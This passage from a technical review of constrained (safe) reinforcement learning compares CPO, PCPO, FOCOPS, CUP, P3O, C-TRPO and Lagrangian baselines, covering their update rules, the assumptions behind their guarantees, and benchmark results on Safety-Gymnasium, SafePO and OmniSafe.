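In theory, each update should solve for both τ and λ. That requires a sum or integral over all possible actions, so Zhang, Vuong and Ross fix τ and adjust λ with the standard multiplier update, plus an upper limit on λ. Their derivation of this update drops a term that should be small when successive policies are close. As implemented, FOCOPS is therefore a Lagrangian method that differs from PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag in its policy update.

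Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, designed CUP as a projection method, like PCPO, but without its linear and quadratic approximations. The first step maximises

average A_R(s, a) − α√D(π_k, π),

which improves the reward and charges for changing the policy. The second step looks for the policy closest to this intermediate one that satisfies

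predicted cost + β√D(π_k, π) ≤ d.

The β term is a safety margin that widens as the policy changes more. Both steps use advantage estimates that average over several time horizons to reduce noise. Earlier papers had used such estimates in practice, and Yang, Ji and colleagues extended the theory to cover them.

*CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer constrained algorithm, describes CUP as explicitly projecting each update onto the feasible set. In practice, CUP approximates the projection by gradient descent on

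distance from the intermediate policy + λ × (predicted cost with margin − d),

and also updates λ by the plain multiplier rule. If λ is too small, the "projected" policy can remain above the limit.

### P3O

P3O has no multiplier update. Zhang, Shen and colleagues start from PPO's clipped objective and add a penalty that applies only when the predicted cost exceeds the limit:

maximise L_R(π) − κ max(0, L_C(π)).

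L_R is PPO's reward objective, and L_C is the predicted excess cost multiplied by 1 − γ. PPO computes its reward estimate with and without clipping the change in action probabilities and uses the lower of the two. P3O does the same for cost but uses the higher estimate, so both methods use the more pessimistic value.

The penalty is exact, meaning that a large enough but finite κ leaves the best compliant policy unchanged. Suppose each extra unit of cost brings 3 units of reward. If κ = 2, each unit above the limit still yields a net gain of 1. If κ = 4, each unit above the limit loses 1, so the best policy sits exactly at the limit. A squared penalty with κ = 4 would put the best policy 0.375 above the limit, because a very small excess would incur almost no penalty. In this example the threshold for κ is 3, which is also the Lagrange multiplier at the solution. Zhang, Shen and colleagues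 prove that κ must be at least as large as the largest multiplier.

That multiplier is unknown before training, and a larger κ also increases the error caused by using the old policy's data. One version of P3O raises κ step by step up to a maximum. The researchers found that a fixed κ worked across their tasks if they first rescaled the advantages to a standard range. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) applies this normalised P3O to a walking robot, with a separate, tunable κ for each constraint.

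### C-TRPO

Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO) is a more recent attempt to fix CPO. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) observe that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the constraint affecting CPO's update only when the policy is already close to the limit. C-TRPO changes the shape of the trust region so that the constraint affects updates earlier.

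Let m = d − J_C(π_k) be the remaining margin and a the predicted increase in cost. C-TRPO replaces TRPO's condition D ≤ δ with

D + βB ≤ δ, where B = φ(m − a) − φ(m) + φ′(m)a.

The experiments use φ(x) = x log x and β = 1. A predicted cost increase of 1 gives B = 0.05 if the margin is 10 and B = 0.31 if the margin is 2. The same increase therefore uses six times as much of the allowed policy change at the smaller margin. An increase larger than the margin makes B infinite, so the trust region contains no policy with a predicted cost above the limit. As β approaches zero, the update approaches CPO's.

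C-TRPO solves this problem with TRPO's usual method. If errors still take the policy over the cost limit, C-TRPO reduces only cost, as CPO does in its recovery step. It resumes optimizing reward only after the cost has fallen to a set fraction of the limit, which is 80% in the experiments. With a limit of 25, a policy that exceeds 25 has to get down to 20 first. Without this rule, a policy that starts out unsafe can get stuck at the limit.

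### Which methods still use a weight on cost

| Method | Weight on cost | How the algorithm sets it |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag | Multiplier | Adjusts a running value after each batch |
| CPO | Multiplier | Solves for a new value at each update |
| PCPO | Size of the projection | Computes a new value at each update |
| FOCOPS | Multiplier | Adjusts a running value, with a cap |
| CUP | Multiplier in the projection | Adjusts a running value |
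| P3O | Penalty factor κ | Fixes it, or raises it on a schedule |
| C-TRPO | Barrier strength β | Fixes it |

The usual contrast between Lagrangian and constrained methods fits CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO reasonably well, but it fits FOCOPS and CUP badly because their multipliers also increase only after the measured cost has exceeded the limit. If either of them beats PPO-Lag, the reason may be its policy update, so the result is weak evidence against updating a multiplier from measured cost. P3O avoids the delay because its penalty responds to the predicted cost of the policy it is currently optimising, but it replaces the multiplier's learning rate with another number to tune.

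### What the guarantees assume

CPO's guarantee is an upper limit on the violation after one update:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which makes the last term about 5,600 times ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so the bound is uninformative whenever ε is above about 0.035. A single state with an average cost advantage that large is enough. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would satisfy the constraint exactly, but its steps are so small that they used the trust-region version instead.

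Even this loose bound applies only if the algorithm solves the original problem exactly. The practical algorithm uses noisy estimates from one batch, linear approximations of reward and cost, and an approximate H⁻¹. The line search cannot catch all the resulting errors, because it checks the new policy against the same estimates. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations on Safety Gym to these approximation errors.

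PCPO has the same bound as CPO if it starts from a compliant policy. If it starts from a policy over the limit, the bound loosens as the violation grows. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues used δ = 0.0001, which makes the extra term ten times smaller than CPO's but also makes the updates smaller.

"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" also reports that the approximation failed in a traffic-light task called Grid, where PCPO with the KL projection violated the constraint more than plain TRPO, which ignores constraints. This happened because the matrix H was so badly conditioned that ten conjugate gradient iterations gave an inaccurate direction for reducing cost. Twenty iterations reduced both the error and the violations. An algorithm with a theoretical safety guarantee can therefore violate constraints more than an unconstrained one because of a numerical setting.

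The guarantee for FOCOPS covers the ideal policy π* but not the error from fitting the network to it. It also assumes that the current policy already meets the cost limit. On two of the eight tasks, training began above the limit, so the running multiplier had to bring the cost down, as it would in PPO-Lag.

With the advantage estimates CUP uses, its bound grows with the number of possible states. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so the bound becomes infinite. Yang, Ji and colleagues say that the violation approaches zero as α and β do. However, a smaller α also lets the policy change more at each update, which loosens the bound.

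C-TRPO has the strongest claims. If the algorithm could compute the reshaped trust region exactly and started from a compliant policy, every later policy would also be compliant. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that an idealised version with infinitely small updates converges to the best compliant policy, assuming exact gradients and a policy flexible enough to represent any behaviour. The real algorithm must estimate the margin and the predicted cost increase from samples. The researchers found that its performance depended closely on the accuracy of those estimates, but they did not analyse what happens with finite samples.

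### The original comparisons with Lagrangian baselines

Each of these papers reported favourable results against at least one Lagrangian baseline. The authors obtained these results with their own code and settings, and independent researchers have since retested most of the methods.

| Method | Tasks with a Lagrangian baseline | Seeds | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO (2017) | Circle with three robots, Gather with two | 5 or 10 | 5 to 10 (Circle), 0.1 to 0.2 (Gather) |
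| PCPO (2020) | Circle and Gather with a point robot | 5 | 5 and 0.1 |
| FOCOPS (2020) | Six speed-limit tasks, two Circle tasks | 10 | 20 to 152, and 50 |
| CUP (2022) | Four running tasks, one Circle task | 10 | 20 to 103, and 50 |
| P3O (2022) | Circle and Gather | 5 | 50 and 0.5 |

Circle works like the Safety-Gymnasium task of the same name. In Gather, the robot collects apples and avoids bombs, so a limit of 0.1 permits one bomb in ten episodes.

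Achiam and colleagues gave their Lagrangian baseline the same trust-region updates as CPO, which makes it close to TRPO-Lag, and used the better of two multiplier learning rates. They reported learning curves but no numerical margin. CPO's cost went almost directly to the limit on all five tasks, while the baseline's often overshot it or fell too low. The baseline usually met the limit by the end, so the advantage they showed was mainly in safety during training. On all but one task, both algorithms constrained a cost that included CPO's learned safety margin. CPO also didn't require choosing a fixed penalty. With the four-legged robot on Circle, a fixed penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 kept the robot from learning to earn any reward.

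The PCPO paper is weaker evidence about Lagrangian methods than its abstract suggests. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues report, on average, 3.5 times fewer violations and around 15% more reward than the previous state of the art, but they compared PCPO mainly with CPO. They plotted the Lagrangian baseline only for the two point-robot tasks, where they found that it was too conservative in optimizing reward and that its cost fluctuated, especially on Circle.

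Zhang, Vuong and Ross made a much more useful comparison. In their speed-limit tasks, the forerunners of Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, they based each limit on half the speed a PPO agent reached after a million training samples. The table gives the average return and cost over ten seeds.

| Task (limit) | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103.1) | 1,291 / 98.8 | 1,586 / 107.8 | 1,406 / 100.3 | 1,830 / 102.8 |
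| HalfCheetah (152.0) | 1,141 / 151.5 | 1,622 / 164.9 | 1,471 / 150.1 | 1,612 / 152.4 |
| Hopper (82.8) | 1,434 / 81.3 | 750 / 87.6 | 1,167 / 80.4 | 1,953 / 81.8 |
| Humanoid (20.1) | 471 / 18.9 | 4,062 / 19.2 | 3,953 / 15.8 | 4,530 / 18.6 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 30 / 24.7 | 21 / 28.6 | 20 / 23.9 | 32 / 25.3 |
| Walker2d (81.9) | 2,074 / 81.7 | 1,153 / 80.8 | 1,040 / 78.1 | 2,486 / 81.3 |
| Ant Circle (50) | 637 / 50.4 | 417 / 50.4 | 391 / 50.0 | 966 / 49.9 |
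| Humanoid Circle (50) | 1,025 / 50.3 | 698 / 49.6 | 671 / 47.9 | 1,106 / 49.9 |

FOCOPS had the highest return on seven of the eight tasks. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lag had a slightly higher return but exceeded the limit by 8.5%. FOCOPS also slightly exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Its lead over the better of the two Lagrangian baselines ranged from 7% on Swimmer, where the confidence intervals overlap, to 52% on Ant Circle.

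The gap between the two Lagrangian baselines was larger than FOCOPS's lead over the higher-scoring one on every task except Ant Circle. On Humanoid, TRPO-Lag's score was more than eight times PPO-Lag's. Since both handle the constraint with a multiplier updated during training, the policy update and its settings evidently mattered at least as much as the constraint handling on these tasks.

The same table, from a paper promoting a rival method, contains good evidence for CPO. CPO's average cost was within the limit on all eight tasks, while TRPO-Lag, which has the same backbone, exceeded it on five, though by less than 1% on Ant Circle. But CPO's return was somewhat lower on every task except Hopper. CPO's large violations on Safety Gym therefore do not carry over to tasks where cost depends directly on the robot's own speed or position.

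Yang, Ji and colleagues used several of the same tasks with almost the same limits, and reported these returns and costs:

| Task (limit) | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1,012 / 112.5 | 481 / 131.1 | 1,663 / 101.3 | 1,744 / 99.1 |
| Hopper (83) | 1,010 / 83.3 | 1,025 / 40.4 | 1,688 / 102.3 | 2,026 / 80.0 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 36 / 54.9 | 27 / 49.6 | 28 / 26.5 | 33 / 23.3 |
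| Humanoid (20) | 322 / 22.9 | 308 / 18.2 | 543 / 20.0 | 1,067 / 19.9 |
| Humanoid Circle (50) | 243 / 41.2 | 384 / 53.8 | 713 / 47.7 | 769 / 48.2 |

CUP was compliant on all five tasks and earned about twice as much as the better Lagrangian baseline on Hopper and Humanoid Circle, and more than three times as much on Humanoid. But the baselines did far worse than they had in the FOCOPS paper two years earlier. TRPO-Lag's return on Humanoid fell from 4,062 to 308, though it was compliant both times. CUP's return of 1,067 is about a quarter of the earlier TRPO-Lag result. FOCOPS and CPO also dropped sharply on this task, so the change was not limited to Lagrangian methods. Differences in code, settings or training length could each explain it. Because a baseline's return can vary thirteenfold between papers, CUP's threefold lead is weak evidence that it is the better method.

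Zhang, Shen and colleagues implemented P3O and FOCOPS in OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents code, which already contained PPO-Lag and CPO. Using the same codebase for all four algorithms removes one source of unfairness. They report that P3O beat the other three on both return and constraint satisfaction in the Circle and Gather tasks.

Most of these results come from tasks without a cluttered floor. Yang, Ji and colleagues did run two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1 and PointButton1, but they used only three seeds and described the results as relatively complex.

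Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO on four navigation and four velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds and 10 million training steps per run. They compared it with nine algorithms: PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, the PID Lagrangian, CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP, P3O and IPO, an older method with a different kind of barrier. They measured final return, final cost and cost regret, a running total of excess cost of the kind Stooke and colleagues had used for the PID Lagrangian.

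C-TRPO's return was competitive with that of the leading algorithms, and its final policies met the cost limit on average, unlike those of CPO and CUP. TRPO-Lag also finished within the limit, but its cost regret was notably higher because its cost oscillated around the limit during training. PCPO's regret was similar to C-TRPO's. P3O had the lowest regret, but it stayed so far below the limit that it lost return.

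FOCOPS and CUP behaved much like TRPO-Lag in this test, with high returns and high cost regret. Milosevic and colleagues group the three as methods that rely on Lagrangian-style optimisation in practice. The results support the view that a running multiplier makes training less safe, but TRPO-Lag's final policies met the cost constraint, so there is little reason to think the multiplier also makes the finished policy worse.

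## The Safety-Gymnasium comparison and its scoring

FOCOPS, CUP and the other competing methods beat Lagrangian baselines in tests that their own developers ran. The 2023 study by Ji and colleagues is a much broader check, as it tested eight constrained methods on the same tasks with the same library, SafePO. It is not fully independent, because Ji and one co-author also helped develop CUP.

### What the study ran

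The full study covers 54 environments and 16 algorithms, 12 of which train a single agent. The main results table shows unconstrained PPO and eight constrained methods: PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, the PID Lagrangian, RCPO, CPO, PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS. The table does not include P3O.

Every constrained method had a cost limit of 25. According to SafePO's documentation, training lasted 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo, as in the 2019 study. Each batch had 20,000 steps, so training took 500 rounds, or 5,000 for Doggo. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, or 256 each for Ant and Doggo, which have more joints to control.

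PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO used the same starting multiplier (0.001) and learning rate (0.035) on every task. The PID Lagrangian also used the same gains throughout, with 0.1 for the current violation, 0.01 for the accumulated violation and 0.01 for the rate of change. With these settings, the multipliers move at very different speeds. If the first batch has an average cost of 50, a violation of 25, PPO-Lag's multiplier rises only to 0.036, while the PID formula without smoothing gives 0.1 × 25 + 0.01 × 25 = 2.75. A difference between PPO-Lag and the PID version could therefore come from the multiplier's speed as well as from the controller's extra terms.

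After training, Ji and colleagues averaged each method's reward and cost over ten evaluation runs that covered several seeds. The main table gives reward as a fraction of PPO's reward on the same task and cost as a multiple of the limit. The limit is 25, so a cost of 1.32 means an average episodic cost of 33. The table gives no measure of spread, so readers can't tell how much a figure would change in a second evaluation.

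### Compliance on the navigation tasks

The counts below come from the main table, which covers the 20 navigation tasks at level 1. A method is "useful" on a task if it is compliant and earns at least a quarter, or at least half, of PPO's reward. The last column counts the tasks on which a method earned the most reward among compliant methods.

| Method | Compliant | Within 10% over the limit | Useful (a quarter) | Useful (half) | Most reward while compliant |
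|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 14 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| CUP | 11 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| PID Lagrangian | 9 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| PCPO | 9 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lag | 8 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| CPO | 8 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| RCPO | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

PPO-Lag met the cost limit on the most tasks, even when a 10% excess is allowed. Its cost averaged 0.84 times the limit over the 20 tasks, and no other method averaged below the limit. CUP met the limit on the second-most tasks, but its cost averaged 1.58 times the limit, the second highest after FOCOPS. CUP's cost was more than five times the limit on both CarButton1 and RacecarButton1, and counting compliant tasks does not distinguish those results from a cost of 26.

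But every method had difficulty complying with the limit. The eight methods complied in only 73 of 160 cases, and only ten of the 87 violations were within 10% of the limit. No method complied on RacecarButton1.

Much of PPO-Lag's lead comes from agents that did very little. On eight of its 14 compliant tasks, its cost was less than half the limit. A Lagrangian agent should settle near the limit, so a cost this low can be a sign that it is too cautious. On six of those eight tasks, PPO-Lag earned less than 15% of PPO's reward, and on RacecarPush1 its reward was negative.

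Requiring a useful reward therefore changes the ranking. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag tie for first with seven tasks each if the agent must earn at least a quarter of PPO's reward, and TRPO-Lag leads with five if the threshold is half. The PID Lagrangian falls from joint third to last. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but Lagrangian methods come first under either.

Lagrangian methods also do well in the last column. On 14 of the 19 tasks where any method complied, a Lagrangian method earned the highest reward among the compliant methods. Some of these wins mean little. PPO-Lag won CarButton1 with 1% of PPO's reward, and the PID Lagrangian won PointButton1 with a slightly negative reward because every other method broke the limit. CUP similarly won DoggoButton1, one of its two wins, with 2% of PPO's reward.

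Constrained agents did better with the Doggo robot than in 2019, when none learned to walk safely. On DoggoCircle1, PPO-Lag earned 77% of PPO's reward with a cost below half the limit. On DoggoGoal1, CPO earned 30% of PPO's reward, also well within the limit. On the Button task, no method that met the limit earned more than 2% of PPO's reward.

Results were similar on the 20 level 2 tasks, which Ji and colleagues report in an appendix. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag each complied on 11, and no other method complied on more than ten. However, PPO-Lag earned more than a tenth of PPO's reward on only three of its 11, all Circle tasks, and it complied on the other eight mostly because it had not learned the task.

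### CPO and TRPO-Lag

CPO and TRPO-Lag give the cleanest comparison in the table because they share a backbone. They performed similarly on the 20 level 1 tasks, and each met the cost limit on eight. CPO's average cost was 1.32 times the limit and its average reward was 0.67, compared with 1.23 times the limit and 0.64 for TRPO-Lag.

Nine of the 20 tasks are based directly on Safety Gym: Goal, Button and Push, each with the Point, Car and Doggo robots. On these nine, CPO's average cost was 0.96 times the limit and TRPO-Lag's was 0.98. This is a large change from the 2019 study, in which CPO had far more excess cost than either Lagrangian method. Safety-Gymnasium altered the Point and Car robots, and SafePO's version of CPO is different code from OpenAI's, so either difference could have contributed to the change. The table gives no reason to think that CPO is generally unable to control cost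 on cluttered floors, and little reason to prefer it.

### How the scoring rule picks the winner

The results on PointGoal1, one of the most common test tasks in this literature, show how much depends on the definition of success:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Reward divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PID Lagrangian | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
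| RCPO | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| PCPO | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| CUP | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| FOCOPS | 0.56 | 1.32 | 0.42 |

With a strict cost limit, four methods qualify (TRPO-Lag, RCPO, PCPO and CUP), and TRPO-Lag ranks first because it has the highest reward. If costs up to 10% over the limit are allowed, CPO also qualifies, with a cost of 27.4, and ranks first. Ranking by lowest cost puts CUP first, although its reward is about a third lower than TRPO-Lag's. Ranking by the ratio of reward to cost puts PCPO first.

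The strict rule follows from the definition of the problem and is close to the one Ray and colleagues used in 2019, which ranked every agent that violated the constraint below every agent that satisfied it. Its weakness is that a tiny difference in measured cost can decide whether an agent passes or fails. On PointPush1, TRPO-Lag's average cost was 24.93, so it passed by 0.07. If single-episode costs had a standard deviation of 30 and the average covered ten independent episodes, its standard error would be about 9.5, which is far too large to distinguish 24.93 from 27.4.

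A tolerance allows for some of this noise and helps the methods that settle near the limit. TRPO-Lag gains the most, going from 8 compliant tasks to 11. But a tolerance also raises the limit for every method, so one that reliably ends at 27 would pass. Reporting the uncertainty of each average would handle noise better, because it would distinguish a reliable excess of 2 from one due to chance.

Neither the lowest-cost rule nor the ratio includes an acceptable level of cost. Elsewhere in their paper, Ji and colleagues compare SafePO with other implementations using a version of the ratio, average reward divided by average cost. On the Humanoid velocity task, CPO earned 0.71 at a cost of 0.01, and PPO-Lag earned 0.72 at a cost of 0.76. Both complied with the cost limit and their rewards were nearly identical, yet the ratio is 71 for CPO and 0.95 for PPO-Lag, because dividing by cost mainly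 favors algorithms that stay further below the limit.

The choice of task affects the comparison as much as the choice of scoring rule. PPO-Lag had the highest cost of the eight methods on PointGoal1, although it met the cost limit more often than any other method across the full set of tasks. A paper that compared its method with this PPO-Lag on PointGoal1 alone would have used a weak baseline.

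Averages over tasks have their own problem. In the Push tasks, PPO earns very little reward, so dividing by its score can produce extreme values. RCPO's reward on PointPush1 was 4.35 and PPO's was 0.82, which gives RCPO a score of 5.30. That one result determines the order of the three methods with the highest average rewards:

| Method | Average reward, 20 tasks | Average reward without PointPush1 |
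|---|---|---|
| RCPO | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| CPO | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.64 | 0.63 |

### Unexplained scores on the Circle tasks

Scores on two other tasks, PointCircle1 and CarCircle1, are hard to interpret because the constrained methods fall into two groups. PPO-Lag, CUP and FOCOPS earned between 0.76 and 0.86 times PPO's reward. TRPO-Lag, the PID Lagrangian, RCPO and CPO earned between 1.61 and 1.72 times PPO's reward, and PCPO earned 1.33 and 1.41 times. If PPO had trained badly, a constrained agent could beat it, but that would not explain why five methods scored so much higher than the other three.

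Longer episodes in some runs might explain this split. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle*, an episode ends after 500 steps and each step outside the boundary adds 1 to the cost, so the total cost should not exceed 500. Yet PPO's average cost on DoggoCircle1 was 828.5, so at least some of the Circle runs had episodes longer than 500 steps. If the five high-scoring methods ran for twice as many steps as the others, their rewards and costs would both be about twice as large. This explanation is unconfirmed, and it doesn't explain why there is no similar split with Ant, Doggo and Racecar.

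Halving the suspect rewards and costs gives a rough estimate of the problem's possible effect. TRPO-Lag, RCPO and CPO would become compliant on PointCircle1, and the PID Lagrangian and PCPO on CarCircle1. Each would gain one compliant task, leaving PPO-Lag well ahead with 14. PPO-Lag would also keep the highest compliant reward on both tasks, though very narrowly. The split makes average rewards less reliable but does not change the compliance ranking much.

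Episode length also affects how strict a limit is. In a 500-step Circle episode, a limit of 25 allows unsafe behaviour in 5% of steps, twice the share it allows in the 1,000-step Goal episodes of Safety-Gymnasium.

### The velocity tasks

Compliance was much easier on the six velocity tasks. Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained algorithms kept their average costs within the limit there. That is true of each method's average over the six tasks, but not of every task:

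| Method | Compliant tasks (of 6) | Average reward | Most reward while compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 5 | 0.55 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lag | 4 | 0.57 | 1 |
| PID Lagrangian | 6 | 0.60 | 3 |
| RCPO | 6 | 0.53 | 0 |
| CPO | 6 | 0.54 | 0 |
| PCPO | 6 | 0.45 | 0 |
| CUP | 6 | 0.56 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 0.55 | 0 |

The largest violation was TRPO-Lag's on Humanoid, with a cost of 59.85, or 2.38 times the limit. TRPO-Lag still averaged 0.98 times the limit over the six tasks because its low costs on other tasks offset this violation, so an average below the limit does not mean that the policy for each task is within it. The other three violations were smaller. FOCOPS reached 1.30 times the limit and PPO-Lag 1.11 on Swimmer, and TRPO-Lag reached 1.01 on HalfCheetah.

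Ji and colleagues also call the differences in reward between the algorithms negligible, which is fair for Humanoid but not for Swimmer or Walker2d. On Humanoid, all eight methods earned between 64% and 73% of PPO's reward. On Swimmer, rewards ranged from 47% for FOCOPS to 91% for the PID Lagrangian. On Walker2d, the PID Lagrangian and PCPO each earned only 27%, about half as much as TRPO-Lag.

The average rewards of PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, CPO, CUP and FOCOPS all lie between 0.54 and 0.57. FOCOPS, which had outscored both Lagrangian baselines on most tasks in its own paper, had the same average reward here as PPO-Lag. CUP won two tasks by only 0.2% each, beating FOCOPS on Ant and CPO on Hopper. Most of these methods were therefore roughly interchangeable in SafePO on simple speed limits. The Lagrangian family had the best average reward, from the PID version, and also the only serious violation.

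### Cost during training

All of these figures describe the finished policies. A designer who trains in simulation may need nothing else, but the case for CPO and its relatives rests largely on what happens before training ends. Two runs can finish at the same cost after very different histories. Suppose each finishes training with these six average episodic costs, one per round of updates, and the limit is 25:

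| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Average costs | 35, 31, 28, 27, 26, 24 | 24, 65, 20, 65, 20, 24 |
| Final cost | 24 | 24 |
| Share of rounds over the limit | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Rounds needed to recover | 5 | 1 each time |
| Total excess cost | 22 | 80 |

Both final policies stay within the limit. During training, Run B breaks the limit less often and recovers faster, but it accumulates almost four times as much excess cost. The choice among measures of training safety can therefore decide which run looks better.

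*CSPO* uses versions of the second and third measures. Its violation frequency is the share of training rounds with an average cost above the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. Its time to safety is the time from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. *CSPO* also measures reward preservation, which is how much performance the agent keeps while it recovers. The paper reports smaller cost oscillations and faster recovery than with Lagrangian baselines, although its method did not have the shortest average recovery time in every case.

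Total cost also doesn't show how unsafe steps are distributed within an episode. One robot might clip 20 different hazards for one step each, while another drives into a single hazard and stays there for 20 steps. Both have an episodic cost of 20. The expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. It is 1 for the first robot and 20 for the second. EMCC is useful if harm builds up with exposure, as it would for a robot standing in a fire. But a robot with 100 separate one-step violations also scores 1, so EMCC works best alongside total cost.

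Ji and colleagues show how much of its training each method spent at different distances from the limit, in bands from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". PPO-Lag spent more of its training in both extreme bands than CPO, which stayed closer to the limit. Ji and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate more than CPO and PCPO, which they call projection-based methods. They do not report consecutive unsafe steps or recovery times.

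The final scores can't confirm or refute this, since an agent that swings widely may happen to be safe when training ends. CPO, the steadier method, had no clear advantage in those scores. It complied on eight navigation tasks, while PPO-Lag complied on 14. However, those two methods use different backbones, and TRPO-Lag complied on eight tasks, the same number as CPO.

Ji and colleagues also say that PCPO has lower average costs and rewards than CPO on both groups of tasks. The table shows this for rewards, but for costs only on the navigation tasks, where PCPO averaged 1.17 times the limit and CPO 1.32. On the velocity tasks, the two had nearly the same average cost, 0.49.

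### The PID version and second-order methods

Ji and colleagues also conclude that a PID controller reduces the oscillation. In their training data, the PID version earned rewards close to PPO-Lag's and entered the "Strongly Unsafe" band less often. OmniSafe's *Case Study* describes the same pattern, with large swings for PPO-Lag and a markedly smaller maximum violation for the PID version. Both findings agree with Stooke and colleagues' experiments.

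The PID Lagrangian's safer training did not lead to safer final policies on the navigation tasks. It met the cost limit on nine of them, while PPO-Lag met it on 14. Its average cost was 1.20 times the limit, compared with 0.84 times for PPO-Lag. Without the two doubtful Circle tasks, its average reward was 0.15, half of PPO-Lag's 0.30. On the velocity tasks, it was the best method overall. The single set of controller gains evidently suited the velocity tasks better than the navigation tasks, though the table can't show whether other gains would have fixed this.

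Finally, Ji and colleagues find that second-order methods (TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO and PCPO), which need second derivatives, earn less reward on velocity tasks. On navigation tasks, they reach similar rewards with fewer and smoother violations.

The velocity result depends mostly on PCPO. The four second-order methods had an average reward of 0.52, compared with 0.57 for the four first-order methods, but the second-order average rises to 0.55 without PCPO. TRPO-Lag earned slightly more reward than PPO-Lag.

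The evidence on navigation is mixed. Leaving out PointCircle1, CarCircle1 and PointPush1, whose scores are doubtful or extreme, 17 tasks remain, or 68 results for each group:

| Group | Compliant results | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order: TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO, PCPO | 29 of 68 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| First-order: PPO-Lag, PID Lagrangian, CUP, FOCOPS | 35 of 68 | 0.23 | 1.34 |

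The second-order methods earned considerably more reward at a slightly lower average cost, but they exceeded the cost limit more often. Their violations were usually smaller, whereas CUP and FOCOPS had several very large ones. Each group also contains two Lagrangian methods, so preferring second-order updates would not settle whether to use a Lagrange multiplier. Within the second-order group, TRPO-Lag had the highest average reward on these 17 tasks, at 0.51, followed by CPO at 0.46.

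## Results from OmniSafe, FSRL and CRAX

SafePO's ranking comes from a single library, so it could partly reflect how one group wrote and tuned its code. The best method overall should also rank first in other libraries and on other tasks. No method does so consistently, though TRPO-Lag performs well in the three further comparisons that include it.

### OmniSafe's on-policy benchmark

OmniSafe's documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results for 20 algorithms, 16 of them constrained, on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Eight are navigation tasks (Goal and Button, each with the Point and Car robots at levels 1 and 2), and six are velocity tasks. The experiments used the same cost limit, batch size and training length as SafePO. The example script for the velocity tasks lists five seeds.

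The table shows average reward and cost on five of the tasks, with unconstrained TRPO for reference:

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointGoal2 | Humanoid velocity | Walker2d velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 27.2 / 45.9 | 36.6 / 55.6 | 25.6 / 202.3 | 8,681 / 718.4 | 6,097 / 914.5 |
| PPO-Lag | 13.0 / 25.8 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 2.0 / 41.2 | 6,624 / 5.9 | 2,982 / 13.5 |
| TRPO-Lag | 18.5 / 23.0 | 27.0 / 26.8 | 4.6 / 26.0 | 6,551 / 59.6 | 3,207 / 15.0 |
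| CPO | 20.5 / 28.8 | 25.5 / 43.3 | 2.5 / 40.8 | 6,465 / 0.2 | 2,075 / 21.9 |
| PCPO | 18.6 / 23.0 | 21.6 / 38.4 | 1.1 / 51.9 | 5,852 / 0.2 | 1,803 / 18.8 |
| FOCOPS | 15.0 / 33.7 | 15.2 / 31.7 | 2.2 / 37.9 | 6,489 / 13.9 | 3,117 / 8.8 |
| CUP | 14.4 / 19.0 | 6.1 / 36.1 | 1.1 / 107.3 | 6,110 / 24.7 | 2,467 / 6.6 |
| P3O | 1.6 / 31.1 | −1.1 / 50.6 | 0.3 / 65.8 | 6,342 / 126.4 | 2,714 / 20.5 |

Over all 14 tasks, the same seven methods compare as follows:

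| Method | Navigation: compliant (of 8) | Navigation: at most 10% over | Navigation: average cost | Velocity: compliant (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 3 | 4 | 32.6 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lag | 2 | 5 | 28.7 | 5 |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 1 | 33.7 | 5 |
| PCPO | 1 | 1 | 42.8 | 6 |
| CUP | 1 | 1 | 78.6 | 6 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 40.1 | 6 |
| P3O | 0 | 0 | 50.3 | 4 |

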